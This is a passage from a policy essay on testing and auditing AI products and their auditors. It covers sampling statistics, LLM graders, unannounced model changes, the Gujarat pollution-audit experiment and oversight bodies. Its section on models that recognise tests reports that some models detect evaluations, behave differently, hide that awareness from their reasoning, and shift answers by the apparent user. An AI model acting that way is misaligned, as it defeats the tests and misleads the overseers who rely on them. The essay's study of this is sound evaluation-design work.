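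Developers could address part of the objection in their contracts by giving up the right to end access in the middle of an assessment and agreeing to rotate the assessors after about a year. Members of the evaluator's staff who never enter the developer's offices could review the draft and decide on its conclusions, if the developer lets them read the evidence.

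## Why products built on language models are hard to test

Even with generous access, an assessor still has to find out how the product behaves. This is fairly simple for a loan calculator, because a tester can work out the right result for each input and expect the same result tomorrow. It is much harder for a product built on a large language model, because customers can type anything, the same question can get different answers, experts may disagree about which answers are acceptable, and the vendor can change the model after the test.

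### Singapore's pilot and sandbox

In a 2025 pilot, the AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit subsidiary of Singapore's communications and media regulator, matched 17 organisations with 16 specialist testing firms to test products that the organisations were already using or about to launch (*Assurance Pilot Main Report*, 2025). The products included a hospital's summaries of medical reports, an airport's public chatbot and a bank's tool for drafting e-mails to wealthy clients. Twelve products served employees and five served outside users. The organisations worried most about inaccurate answers, followed by breaches of their industry's rules and offensive or harmful content.

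Most testers ran only a few hundred test cases, though two ran tens or hundreds of thousands. Many projects took the two sides 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks. In 13 of the 17 cases, the testers struggled to find or create suitable test data. Confidentiality hindered testing in five cases, as did slow or limited access to the product's interface. Testers couldn't follow the product's intermediate steps in four cases and had trouble getting repeatable results in three.

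The foundation advised other organisations to choose tests for the risks of their own product, expect to create much of the test data, check intermediate steps as well as final answers, and use language models as graders only with careful human checks. It also found that organisations underestimated how much of their own experts' time the work would take. The foundation didn't ask to see the test results, so readers can learn a lot from the pilot about how testers work, but not how often the products failed.

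A permanent programme, the *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), followed in July 2025. It extended testing to AI agents, data leaks and prompt injection (Siew, 2025, *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents, detect prompt injections*). By May 2026 it had covered 30 applications from 14 sectors (AI Verify Foundation, 2026). The latest 13 projects included an agent that helps with hiring, an accounting product and a chatbot that advises junior doctors on treatment and doses. The testing firm Vulcan tested one company's internal chatbot in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters.

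### Questions the tester didn't think of

Users of the Thai chatbot could ask the same question in at least four ways, and users of most products vary their wording far more. A tester of the imaginary bank's website assistant might ask "What is the overdraft fee?" A customer might write "u took money off me AGAIN why", and the assistant would have to work out that this is about an overdraft. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) met this problem when it studied whether chatbots admit to being machines. Earlier research had relied almost entirely on questions that researchers or machines wrote, such as "Are you a robot?" The institute instead asked 784 people from 49 countries how they would try to find out.

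Since nobody can test every question, the bank has to infer the failure rate from a sample. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after a clean test:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 300 clean tests the bound is about 1%. If the true failure rate were higher, all 300 tests would pass less than one time in twenty. A rate of 1% would mean 10,000 failures in a million conversations. To bring the bound down to 0.01%, the bank needs about 30,000 clean tests, and even then it can't rule out 100 failures in a million. If one of the original 300 answers is wrong, the bound rises to about 1.6%. Most of the testers in Singapore had a few hundred cases each, so they could not have ruled out a failure rate of around 1% even if every answer had been correct.

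Specialists can get this arithmetic wrong too. A tester needs about 92,000 prompts to catch a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence. In a guest article for AI Verify Foundation, a founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI writes that it takes about 10,000, but that many prompts give only a 63% chance of seeing the failure even once.

The formula also assumes the tests are independent. Suppose the bank writes 30 questions and words each one ten ways. If the assistant tends to get all ten versions right or all ten wrong, the bank has learned little more than it would from 30 tests, for which the bound is nearly 10%.

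Unrepresentative tests are an even bigger problem. Suppose 5% of customers ask about joint accounts, the assistant gets a fifth of those answers wrong, and the test leaves the subject out. These questions alone produce a failure rate of 1%, which testing other subjects won't reveal, however many tests are run.

The best remedy is to draw test questions at random from real conversations, after removing personal details. A new product has no real conversations yet, so testers have to invent customers. For Changi Airport's chatbot, Guardrails AI worked with the airport to invent types of traveller, then used a language model to generate large numbers of questions they might ask. Such simulations are good at finding rare faults, but testers can't use them to estimate the failure rate for real customers without knowing how often those customers ask each kind of question. The bank should also test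 its most dangerous subjects separately, because a low average failure rate can hide a high one on, say, stolen cards.

### Answers that vary between runs

A language model usually picks each word partly at random from a list of likely ones. Removing that randomness makes answers more consistent but not always identical. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) explains that the computer processes many customers' requests together, and the mix of requests can slightly alter the calculation. Successive requests may also go to different machines.

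A model's results can vary widely between runs of the same test. *When Elo Lies* (2026) gave models the same programming contests three times and calculated a chess-style rating for each run. One model, MiniMax-M2, scored 1,832 on the first run, 1,503 on the second and 1,483 on the third. *GardenBench* (2026) cites research by Mehta in which agents' success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when they had to succeed on all eight runs. If every task had the same 60% chance of success on each run, agents would succeed all eight times on fewer than 2% of tasks, so they must have done some tasks quite reliably and others only occasionally.

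Averages over many tasks are often steadier than results on single tasks. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) repeated its whole test three times for two models, and the standard deviation of their success rates was only 1.2 and 0.7 percentage points. Results on individual tasks could still vary widely between runs, since good and bad luck partly cancel out in the average. A buyer may need only a few runs to compare two vendors' averages, but a steady average is less reassuring to a customer who asks one question and gets one answer.

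*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency separately from accuracy. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A consistent failure is easier for the bank to find and fix than an occasional one. If the assistant misquotes a fee every time, a tester will see the mistake by asking once. If it misquotes the fee one time in ten, the tester has to ask 29 times for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake. That much repetition is worthwhile only for the few questions on which a wrong answer could cost a customer a lot of money.

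### Who decides what counts as a good answer

Many products built on language models write text that has no single correct version, so testers can't simply mark it right or wrong. When Changi General Hospital tested its summaries of medical reports, a general score for completeness could give every fact the same weight, even though a summary of a colonoscopy report may be useless if it leaves out the number of polyps. Standard measures can also be ambiguous. "Faithfulness" may mean that the source supports everything in the answer or only that nothing in the source contradicts it. If a bank's assistant invents a discount that the bank's documents never mention, the answer fails under the first definition but passes under the second.

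The hospital's tester, Softserve, made the testing easier by splitting the task. It compared the facts the model had extracted with a medical expert's list, then compared the recommendation with the one that followed from those facts under standard medical guidelines. Ordinary software could make both comparisons. The bank could do the same by checking separately whether the assistant found the right fee document, copied the right number and explained it clearly, and only the last check would need much judgement.

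For what remains, most testers in the pilot used a second language model as a grader, because people can't read tens of thousands of answers. The grader makes mistakes of its own. Suppose it catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of good answers, and the assistant's true failure rate is 1%. Out of 10,000 answers, 100 are failures and the grader flags 80 of them. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 good answers. The share of its flags that are real is therefore:

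(0.80 × 0.01) / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99) = 29%

A bank that took the flags at face value would report a failure rate of 2.8%, nearly three times the true rate. It would also miss 20 real failures. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction from medical screening, which for the bank looks like this:

failure rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

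With the bank's numbers, (0.0278 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) gives the correct 1%. But the bank has to estimate the grader's error rates from answers that people have also marked. When failures are rare, the result is very sensitive to the false-flag rate. Suppose staff mark 100 bad answers and 200 good ones. Under Lee and colleagues' formula for the margin of error, the true failure rate could be anywhere from zero to about 3%. If staff mark 5,000 good answers instead of 200, the range narrows to about 0.4% to 1.7%.

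Having staff read all 278 flagged answers would often be cheaper. They would find the 80 real failures, and dividing 80 by the catch rate of 80% gives the expected total of 100. This estimate still depends on knowing the catch rate. Missed failures also weaken the earlier result for clean tests. If the grader misses a fifth of failures, 300 tests without a confirmed failure give an upper bound of about 1.25% on the failure rate, and a bound of 0.01% needs about 37,500 tests. The grader would wrongly flag about 750 of those answers, which staff would have to read.

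The correction can also fail when the bank changes models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) scores a grader by adding the share of good answers it accepts to the share of bad answers it rejects, then subtracting 1. A perfect grader scores 1, a grader that guesses scores 0, and the bank's grader scores 0.78. On a set of biology questions, one grader scored 0.53 on answers from one model but only 0.18 on answers from another. When Fiedler used error rates measured on one model to correct the results for both, the comparison could favour the worse model with high confidence.

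The same thing could happen at the bank. Suppose the vendor's new model doubles the failure rate to 2% but writes more smoothly, so the grader wrongly flags only 1% of its good answers. The grader then flags 2.58% of all answers. Correcting this with the grader's old error rates gives a failure rate of 0.74%, so the bank concludes that the new model is better. People therefore need to mark a new sample of answers after a change of model before the bank can trust the grader again.

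### Changes that nobody announces

A test result applies only to the version tested. After an update, the bank has 300 clean tests of the old version and none of the new one. The new version may behave almost identically, but the old tests don't establish the 1% bound for it. A provider can also change the product without switching to a new model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists further training, compression to save computing costs and changes to the provider's own standing instructions. In 2025, altered instructions reached users of the Grok chatbot on X in three incidents. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

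Chauvin and colleagues measured how often such changes happen. A model calculates a probability for each candidate word before it picks one, and some providers show customers the highest of these probabilities. The researchers sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, each offering one model from one provider, and recorded the probabilities for the first word or word fragment of the reply. A lasting shift in these probabilities suggested that something had changed. In separate tests on models the researchers had altered themselves, the method could detect a single step of extra training.

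Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, belonging to seven of the ten providers. That is about one change per endpoint every 14 months. Fireworks had nine changes at 14 endpoints, while OpenAI had none at 19. All but three changes affected models with public weights, which many companies host for customers. The hosting company can alter how such a model runs, though a bank that rents one may assume that it can't change because anyone can download it.

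Nobody confirmed the 37 changes, and the method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or show whether the answers got worse. It works only where the provider reveals probabilities, as 23% of the reachable endpoints on the gateway OpenRouter did. It may also have missed other changes. Even so, 37 unexplained shifts are good reason not to treat a version name as proof that nothing has changed.

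Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify that the system they tested is the one in use, including its configuration. The bank can verify its own parts of the system by comparing files. For the vendor's model, it can ask for a fixed version guaranteed until a set date and run a cheap check like Chauvin and colleagues' to see whether the vendor changes the model before then.

### Tools and retrieved documents

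The bank's assistant can fail even if the model never changes. To answer a question about a fee, it may have to identify the customer's account type, search for the right document, find the current price, apply any discount and write the reply. If each of these five steps works 99% of the time and the errors are independent, all five work only about 95% of the time. The document search may return last year's price list, or the account software may respond too slowly, so the model answers without the customer's account data.

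Agents also choose their own steps, so a tester may never see the sequence that leads to a failure. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites research in which agents took between 2.0 and 4.2 different sequences of actions in ten runs of the same task, and inconsistency predicted failure. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two sets of agent tasks, rewording instructions, making tools fail, and changing details such as the date format or the order of fields in a database. Across 24 months of model releases, the agents became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable.

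The bank can copy these tests by switching off the account software for a few minutes in a test version, swapping "03/04" for "4 March" and checking whether the assistant asks for help or invents an answer. Testers also need a record of each step so that, when the final answer is wrong, they can tell whether the search, the account software or the model caused the error. Without one, the bank may replace a working model when the error came from someone uploading the wrong file.

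### Evidence in several companies' hands

Often no single company has the whole record. If a bank offers customers an AI assistant, the bank holds their questions and complaints, but a software firm may have built the assistant and kept its logs, a hosting company may run the model, and a fourth company may have trained it. Suppose the assistant starts misquoting fees in April. The software firm and the model's developer can both truthfully say that they haven't changed the code or the model. Nobody asks the hosting company, which compressed the model in March to save money, so the likely cause goes unnoticed.

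Asking the provider may not help either. Chauvin and colleagues contacted some of the providers about suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The researchers had no contract with the providers. A bank that pays for the service has more leverage, but only if it asked for notice of changes before it signed.

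A good contract would require each supplier to announce changes in advance, keep the old version running long enough for a retest, and answer an assessor's questions. The assistant should also store, with every answer, the versions of the model and instructions, the documents it retrieved and the results from each tool. An assessor can then pick one bad answer and trace it through each company involved. Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor to bring together the evidence from different specialists, an arrangement worth copying for ordinary products.

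### Models that recognise a test

All these methods rely on the model behaving the same way in a test as with customers. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may then behave differently. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of ordinary conversations but never when it detects a test. The tester will measure a rate of 1% if the model detects half the tests, and 0.1% if it detects 95% of them.

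A common way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often models mention, unprompted, that they might be in a test. In 2025 Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 told a tester "I think you're testing me", and Fortune (2025) reported that similar remarks appeared in about 13% of transcripts from one automated assessment. Anthropic still considered the model safe, but called the finding an urgent sign that its test scenarios needed to be more realistic.

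Counting a model's remarks about being tested has since become less useful. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a British government comparison of two later Claude models. When testers asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified a test 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% of cases to 2.3%, so a tester who only read the transcripts would have concluded that the newer model recognised tests less often.

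Access to a model's internals doesn't yet let testers reliably detect when it recognises a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of the model Qwen3.5-27B to print the sign "§" whenever it recognised a test and to stop mentioning tests in its reasoning. They then tried three families of methods for reading the model's internal calculations, but none reliably predicted the sign, even though the model relied on fairly obvious clues. The model printed the sign on 99.7% of questions from a well-known multiple-choice exam, 5% of a set of harmful requests and about 15% of real conversations. These results come from one specially trained model, but they suggest that questions in an exam format are particularly easy to recognise as tests.

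It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In research that Donnelly and colleagues review, adding thoughts about testing to a model's reasoning, or removing them, changed how often it took covert actions. Another study made similar changes to the reasoning of models with public weights and found at most small effects on their answers. The danger also depends on what the assessor measures. A model that recognises a test can hide a willingness to deceive, but recognising the test won't help it quote the correct fee if the document it was given is wrong.

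Models can also respond differently depending on who seems to be asking. In August 2026, Transluce published *User awareness in frontier models*, a study of this by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues. They presented Claude with 280 user identities through Claude Code, a programming tool that shows the model the user's e-mail address. The identities were split equally among well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. Claude's tasks included predicting its own behaviour in a dilemma, estimating whether it could solve a hard problem, grading answers and responding to borderline requests.

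The average effects were small but statistically clear. Compared with ordinary users, well-known AI figures got:

- 1.4 percentage points less confidence that the model would act as it had said
- 1.5 points less confidence that it could solve hard problems
- grades that were 0.11 points lower out of 10.

The model didn't refuse these people's borderline requests noticeably more or less often. Some individuals had much larger effects. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, the model's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5.0 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. For Emily Bender, it was 14 points more likely to do so. Safety researchers made up 23 of the 280 identities but eight of the ten with the largest overall effects.

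The researchers then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Her identity lowered 22 models' confidence in their own behaviour, and the drop was statistically significant for 16. The models' reasoning rarely revealed this effect. In the main experiment, the user's identity appeared in the reasoning in 0.84% of trials and the possibility of a test in 1.5%.

These results are a warning mainly for people who test frontier models under their own names. Most of the shifts were in how the model described itself or graded others, so they don't give an error rate for a bank. Invented employees of AI organisations also produced smaller shifts than famous ones. Still, a tester can easily avoid the problem by using ordinary customer accounts and varying the names. Replaying real conversations also helps, since they contain fewer signs of a test. The assessor can then compare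 the results with logs from normal use. A large gap would suggest that the test conditions had affected the model.

### Keeping a conclusion up to date

Many things can invalidate a test result, so an assessor should state the conditions the result depends on. For the bank, a useful conclusion might read: "From 3 to 7 March, this assistant gave no wrong answers to 300 questions drawn at random from February's conversations. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 1%. This applies to the listed versions of the model, instructions, documents and tools, and to customers who ask about the same subjects in similar proportions." This conclusion wouldn't cover business customers if the bank opened the assistant to them in June.

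Brundage and colleagues suggest that the faster something changes, the more often it should be checked. An assessor might review the developer's management once or twice a year, look at new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitor settings and behaviour automatically and continuously. They acknowledge that nobody has agreed how large a change should trigger a new assessment. A new model should trigger one, but a spelling correction in the bank's instructions probably shouldn't. For changes in between, the bank could test the product on a short set of important questions and order a full retest if any answer gets worse.

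A short retest will catch serious faults but miss moderate ones. If an update doubles the failure rate from 1% to 2%, the bank should expect about six failures in 300 questions instead of three, which could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling at the usual 5% significance level, the bank needs about 2,300 accurately graded questions for each version. The questions also have to stay secret, because a model that has learned the answers will pass whether or not it has improved. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to keep test questions or train on them.

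Monitoring can cost almost nothing or a great deal, depending on what it is meant to detect. In the table below, the first three costs are Chauvin and colleagues' estimates for hourly checks of one endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices. The fourth comes from *GardenBench*, and the last from the Singapore pilot. The estimate for grading the bank's conversations assumes 50,000 questions a month, a failure rate of 1%, the grader described earlier and three minutes for a person to read each flagged answer.

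| Check | What it can reveal | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly one-letter probe | That the model or the way it runs has changed | $0.14 a year |
| Hourly comparison of replies to 25 prompts | Larger changes | $146 a year |
| Hourly test with 100 algebra questions | Changes that affect algebra answers | $332 a year |
| Daily run of a varied set of tests | Gradual drift in scores and answers | Under $50 a run, or up to about $18,000 a year |
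| Automated grading of all the bank's conversations | Wrong answers to real customers | About 70 staff hours a month, plus computing |
| Outside test of the whole product | Whether it meets the bank's criteria after a major change | Often 50 to 100 hours each time |

Even modest costs can end a monitoring project. One attempt to test five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, according to Chauvin and colleagues. The bank can spend less by running the one-letter probe continuously and paying for a larger test only when the probe shows a change. It would still need to grade some real conversations, because the probe won't detect a wrong fee list or a new kind of customer. Grading a random tenth of them would cut the staff time to about seven hours a month. But the bank would take longer to notice a new fault, and more customers would get the wrong answer in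 the meantime.

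## Independence, competence and the checking of auditors

A firm that tests an AI product for 100 hours may find the worst fault in the last ten, but it has a reason to stop before then if it hopes to work for the same client next year. Auditors in other industries face the same conflict. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that they knew of no market in which the audited party doesn't hire the auditor directly.

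### Five threats and their safeguards

Suppose the imaginary bank pays a testing firm to check its website assistant. If the firm expects the bank to dispute the last instalment after a bad report, its income depends on its findings. A fixed fee, paid in advance, removes that pressure. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies that similarly required upfront payment for ratings. But as long as the bank pays for the testing, the firm could still lose next year's fee over a bad report.

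The choice of auditor is a separate problem, because the bank could pick a lenient firm even if someone else paid. It might ask three firms how they would treat a missing test result and hire the most lenient. Every firm would then benefit from a reputation for leniency. The complete remedy is for an outside body to assign the auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose a milder remedy, standard terms of engagement, so that a developer can't choose an auditor for offering an easy scope. Firms could still compete by judging leniently within those terms.

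If the testing firm also advised the bank on its filters, it would have to criticise its own work whenever the filters failed. It might also go easy on the audit to protect a more lucrative advisory contract. The usual safeguard is to ban firms from doing both jobs for the same client, as ISO does for certifiers of AI management systems. The ban also has to cover sister companies, because otherwise another company in the same group could give the advice.

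Staff also move between auditors and the companies they audit. An engineer who leaves a developer may soon be checking former colleagues' work, and an auditor may be hoping for a job at the company under audit. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for moves in both directions. In a small field, these can exclude much of the needed expertise, since the people who know where a developer's problems lie have often worked for one. A ban that covers only the person's former employer would exclude fewer people than a ban on the whole industry.

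Dependence on continued access is the hardest threat to remove, because changing who pays doesn't help. METR already works unpaid at Anthropic and OpenAI but still needs them to give it access. An auditor needs a right of access that lasts until the report is out, whatever the early findings. A contract can provide this for one assessment, and a law can provide it every year, though under the Illinois act the developer can still hire a different auditor the next time.

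Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be required to disclose their financial relationships with the companies they audit. Disclosure takes little effort and is worth having, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. A reader who learns that an auditor earns a third of its income from one developer has reason to be suspicious but still can't tell how much to discount the report.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

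The best evidence on these safeguards comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 its most polluting plants have had to commission a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visit three times a year, measure the plant's air and water pollution and report to the state regulator.

The plants chose and paid their auditors, and hardly anyone checked the auditors' work, although the rules already looked strict. Each audit team needed members with degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and had to renew its certificate every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for a false report. But some auditors and plants told the economists that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. That was well below the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors had presumably not taken them.

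Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for two years, starting in 2009. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. It was 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to pay for proper measurements and leave a modest profit. Plants under the old rules reported paying an average of 24,000.
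3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The economists call these visits backchecks.
4. In the second year, the fee also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

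Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules. For particulate air pollution, the auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, with 73% of readings in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found only 19% of readings in that band and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

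The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%, though an implausible number of particulate readings still fell just below the limit. Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they were less likely to report that a plant was within the limits if the new rules applied to it. This is perhaps the most useful result for anyone designing an audit system, because it shows that Gujarat could get more honest reports without finding more honest firms.

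Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants in the comparison group, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. Part of this difference came from a few extremely dirty comparison plants. Capping the most extreme readings reduced the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though the economists had reasons to think those readings were real.

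However, the share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. This is probably because the regulator punished extreme violations far more often than small ones. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit. The dirtiest plants therefore risked much more from an honest report, and they were the ones that cut their pollution.

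Duflo and colleagues made all the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that each depends on the others. Auditors who receive a higher fee without any checks can pocket the extra money. Backchecks do little if plants can still reward a lenient firm with more work, and random assignment doesn't help if the fee won't cover the measurements. There is some separate evidence for the accuracy bonus, since the pollution levels in auditors' reports jumped when it began, but they didn't randomise its introduction.

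Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, so neither regulators nor auditors have any say, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong. J-PAL gives no figures on how honest the statewide audits have been. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the effects might fade, for example if backcheckers began to collude with the auditors.

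### How far the results apply to AI

For a backcheck in Gujarat, the college measured the same pollutant at the same place as the auditor, using the same technology, and compared the two readings.

Some AI audits could work this way. Suppose an auditor reports that the bank's assistant gave 10 wrong answers to 2,000 questions. A second laboratory puts the same questions to the same version and finds 14. That difference could easily be chance, since the assistant's answers vary between runs. If the laboratory finds 60, the auditor would need to explain the difference. The comparison works only if the bank has kept the old version running and both testers mark answers by the same rules. Someone must arrange both before the first test.

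Most conclusions about frontier developers aren't like this. No instrument measures whether the risk of catastrophe is low. METR thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold, Anthropic thought they hadn't, and both could have been reporting honestly. An accuracy bonus would be harmful here because it would pay auditors to guess what the second auditor will think, and two auditors who missed the same problem would both earn the full fee.

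Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical way to check inspectors, in which the person who hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. For AI, an overseer could remove ten approvals from a copy of a change log, or train a copy of a model to misbehave in certain conversations, and count how many of the planted faults the auditor finds. Planted faults might be easier to find than natural ones, so a good score wouldn't prove that the auditor finds most real problems, but a bad score would be strong evidence that the auditor misses real problems too.

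Random assignment is also harder to arrange for frontier AI developers. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms were working at the plants, and each visit took about a day. An assessor of a frontier developer may need weeks to learn how the company trains its models, and there are few assessors to choose from. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has to learn a lot about each client. An outside body could assign an auditor to a developer for three years and then appoint a different one, which would still prevent the developer from picking or dismissing its auditor.

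Plants knew the dates of their audits in advance, so they could run their pollution controls on the day and switch them off afterwards. An AI company can similarly give the tester a specially prepared version of its model. A model that recognises a test may behave better even if the company has not altered it. Unannounced tests through ordinary customer accounts prevent the company from preparing a special version for the tester and make the model less likely to recognise the test.

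Honest reports changed the plants' behaviour because the regulator had a record of acting on evidence. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten. An AI developer that faces only a small fine could receive an accurate, damning report and not change its behaviour.

The experiment is therefore a better guide for ordinary AI products than for the most capable models. There are many recruitment and credit-scoring systems, tests for discrimination produce numbers that a second laboratory can check, and regulators can order companies to fix or withdraw the systems. A trial with a few hundred of these products would be feasible and show whether the result holds outside environmental auditing.

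### Who should pay

Credit ratings provide some evidence that the source of payment matters. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Strobl and Xia, who compared the ratings that the same companies received from an agency they paid and from one that investors paid. The two sets of ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business to lose.

| Who pays | Advantage | Weakness |
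|---|---|---|
| The auditee | Money is available at once, and the company that creates the risk bears the cost | The auditor may soften a report to keep the client |
| A pooled fund | No single developer can cut an auditor's income | Somebody has to set fees and choose auditors; developers may leave a voluntary fund |
| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate a risk | They have little reason to look for harm beyond the limits of their policies |
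| Governments | Auditors don't need to please a commercial client | Budgets and salaries are limited, and ministers may want a particular result |

Most AI assurance, including Accenture's work for Anthropic, uses the first model. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

A pooled fund is the closest to the arrangement tested in Gujarat. Suppose six developers each pay the same amount every year into a fund that hires all their auditors. A developer that dislikes its report can't withhold the auditor's fee. But if membership is voluntary, it can threaten to leave, and the fund's managers may start to worry about losing the developer as much as an auditor it hired directly would. The fund may also come to act as a trade body, since all six developers would prefer undemanding audits. A compulsory levy, with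 the developers kept off the committee that picks auditors, would avoid both problems.

Insurers may want to keep a large customer, as auditors do. Governments can pay for tests that no company would buy, but their testing institutes still depend on developers for access to AI systems before release.

The Gujarat scheme suggests that people may worry too much about who pays for an audit. J-PAL reports that under the statewide rules, plants pay a fixed fee but can't choose the auditor or negotiate the price. AI companies could pay on the same terms, without taxpayer money or a large new fund. Someone would still have to set the fee high enough to cover a proper audit.

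### An auditor of auditors

Financial auditing faced a crisis in 2001 and 2002, when the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom collapsed after false accounting that their auditor had not stopped. Congress responded by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit that oversees the auditors of companies listed in America. It decides which firms may audit these companies, inspects samples of their work, investigates failures and imposes fines. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves the PCAOB's standards.

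Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a similar body for frontier AI. Government would have the final say on its standards, which would give them legitimacy, but the body would stay outside government so that it could move as fast as the private sector. It could punish bad auditors, for instance by revoking their accreditation. It would supervise some of the authors' employers, though established firms can also benefit from rules that keep newcomers out.

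Such a body could do for AI what the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. It could pick an audit, read the unredacted evidence, repeat some of the tests and decide whether the auditor's conclusion was justified. This would make heavily redacted reports, like METR's on Anthropic, easier to trust.

But an overseer of AI auditors would have to check a larger share of the work than the 20% that was backchecked in Gujarat. At that rate, an auditor in Gujarat who faked ten readings had about an 89% chance of having at least one of them backchecked (1 − 0.8^10). An AI auditor that signs three reports a year would have only a 49% chance of having any of them checked. With so few large developers, the overseer should probably review every audit, at least for the first few years.

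Oversight has not prevented problems with company audits. KPMG was under the PCAOB's supervision when it approved the accounts of the three banks that failed in 2023. Congress also let companies keep choosing and paying their auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but the proposal failed. An AI overseer modelled on the PCAOB would have the same weakness unless it also assigned auditors or set their fees.

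An official overseer of auditors would also need staff who understand frontier models, and developers, auditors and government institutes already compete for the same people. Until an overseer exists, Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for independent studies of how good the audits and auditors are, and to publish the results. They also propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practice, which would give auditors a reason not to cut corners in the meantime.

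Accusations against the start-up Delve illustrate the risk to customers who can't inspect an auditor's files. Delve sells software that automates compliance with rules such as those on health data. *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), published in the MIT student newspaper The Tech, reports that a former client, writing under a pseudonym, accused the company of generating fake compliance reports and using auditors that were fronts for foreign certification mills. The founders deny this and call the client's posts a smear campaign based on fabricated claims and data taken out of context. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, which one founder described as just "parting ways".

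The Tech doesn't confirm the accusations, and removal from a directory doesn't prove them. The dispute is about compliance paperwork rather than tests of AI models. But an inspector could answer the central factual question by picking 20 of the reports, asking the auditors for the original evidence behind each and contacting the clients' staff. A customer with only an anonymous post and a denial can't make these checks.

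American state legislators have proposed parts of an oversight system. California's AB 1405, introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out certain audits, and would let members of the public report misconduct. A public list would make it easier to trace a bad auditor from client to client, but enrolment doesn't show that an auditor does good work.

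California's SB 813 would have the state approve private organisations to certify AI models. An early version also gave certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries. That protection would give developers a strong reason to seek certification from the least demanding organisation, so the state would have to be willing to withdraw an organisation's approval. Virginia's HB 797 moves towards a similar system.

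### Registering people, certifying methods, accrediting firms

Gujarat's auditors filed false reports despite having the right degrees, but an honest auditor also needs to understand language models to be useful. In its September 2025 roadmap, DSIT said it is hard to judge the quality of existing AI assurance qualifications, and that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of them. It also cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. DSIT compared three ways of raising standards.

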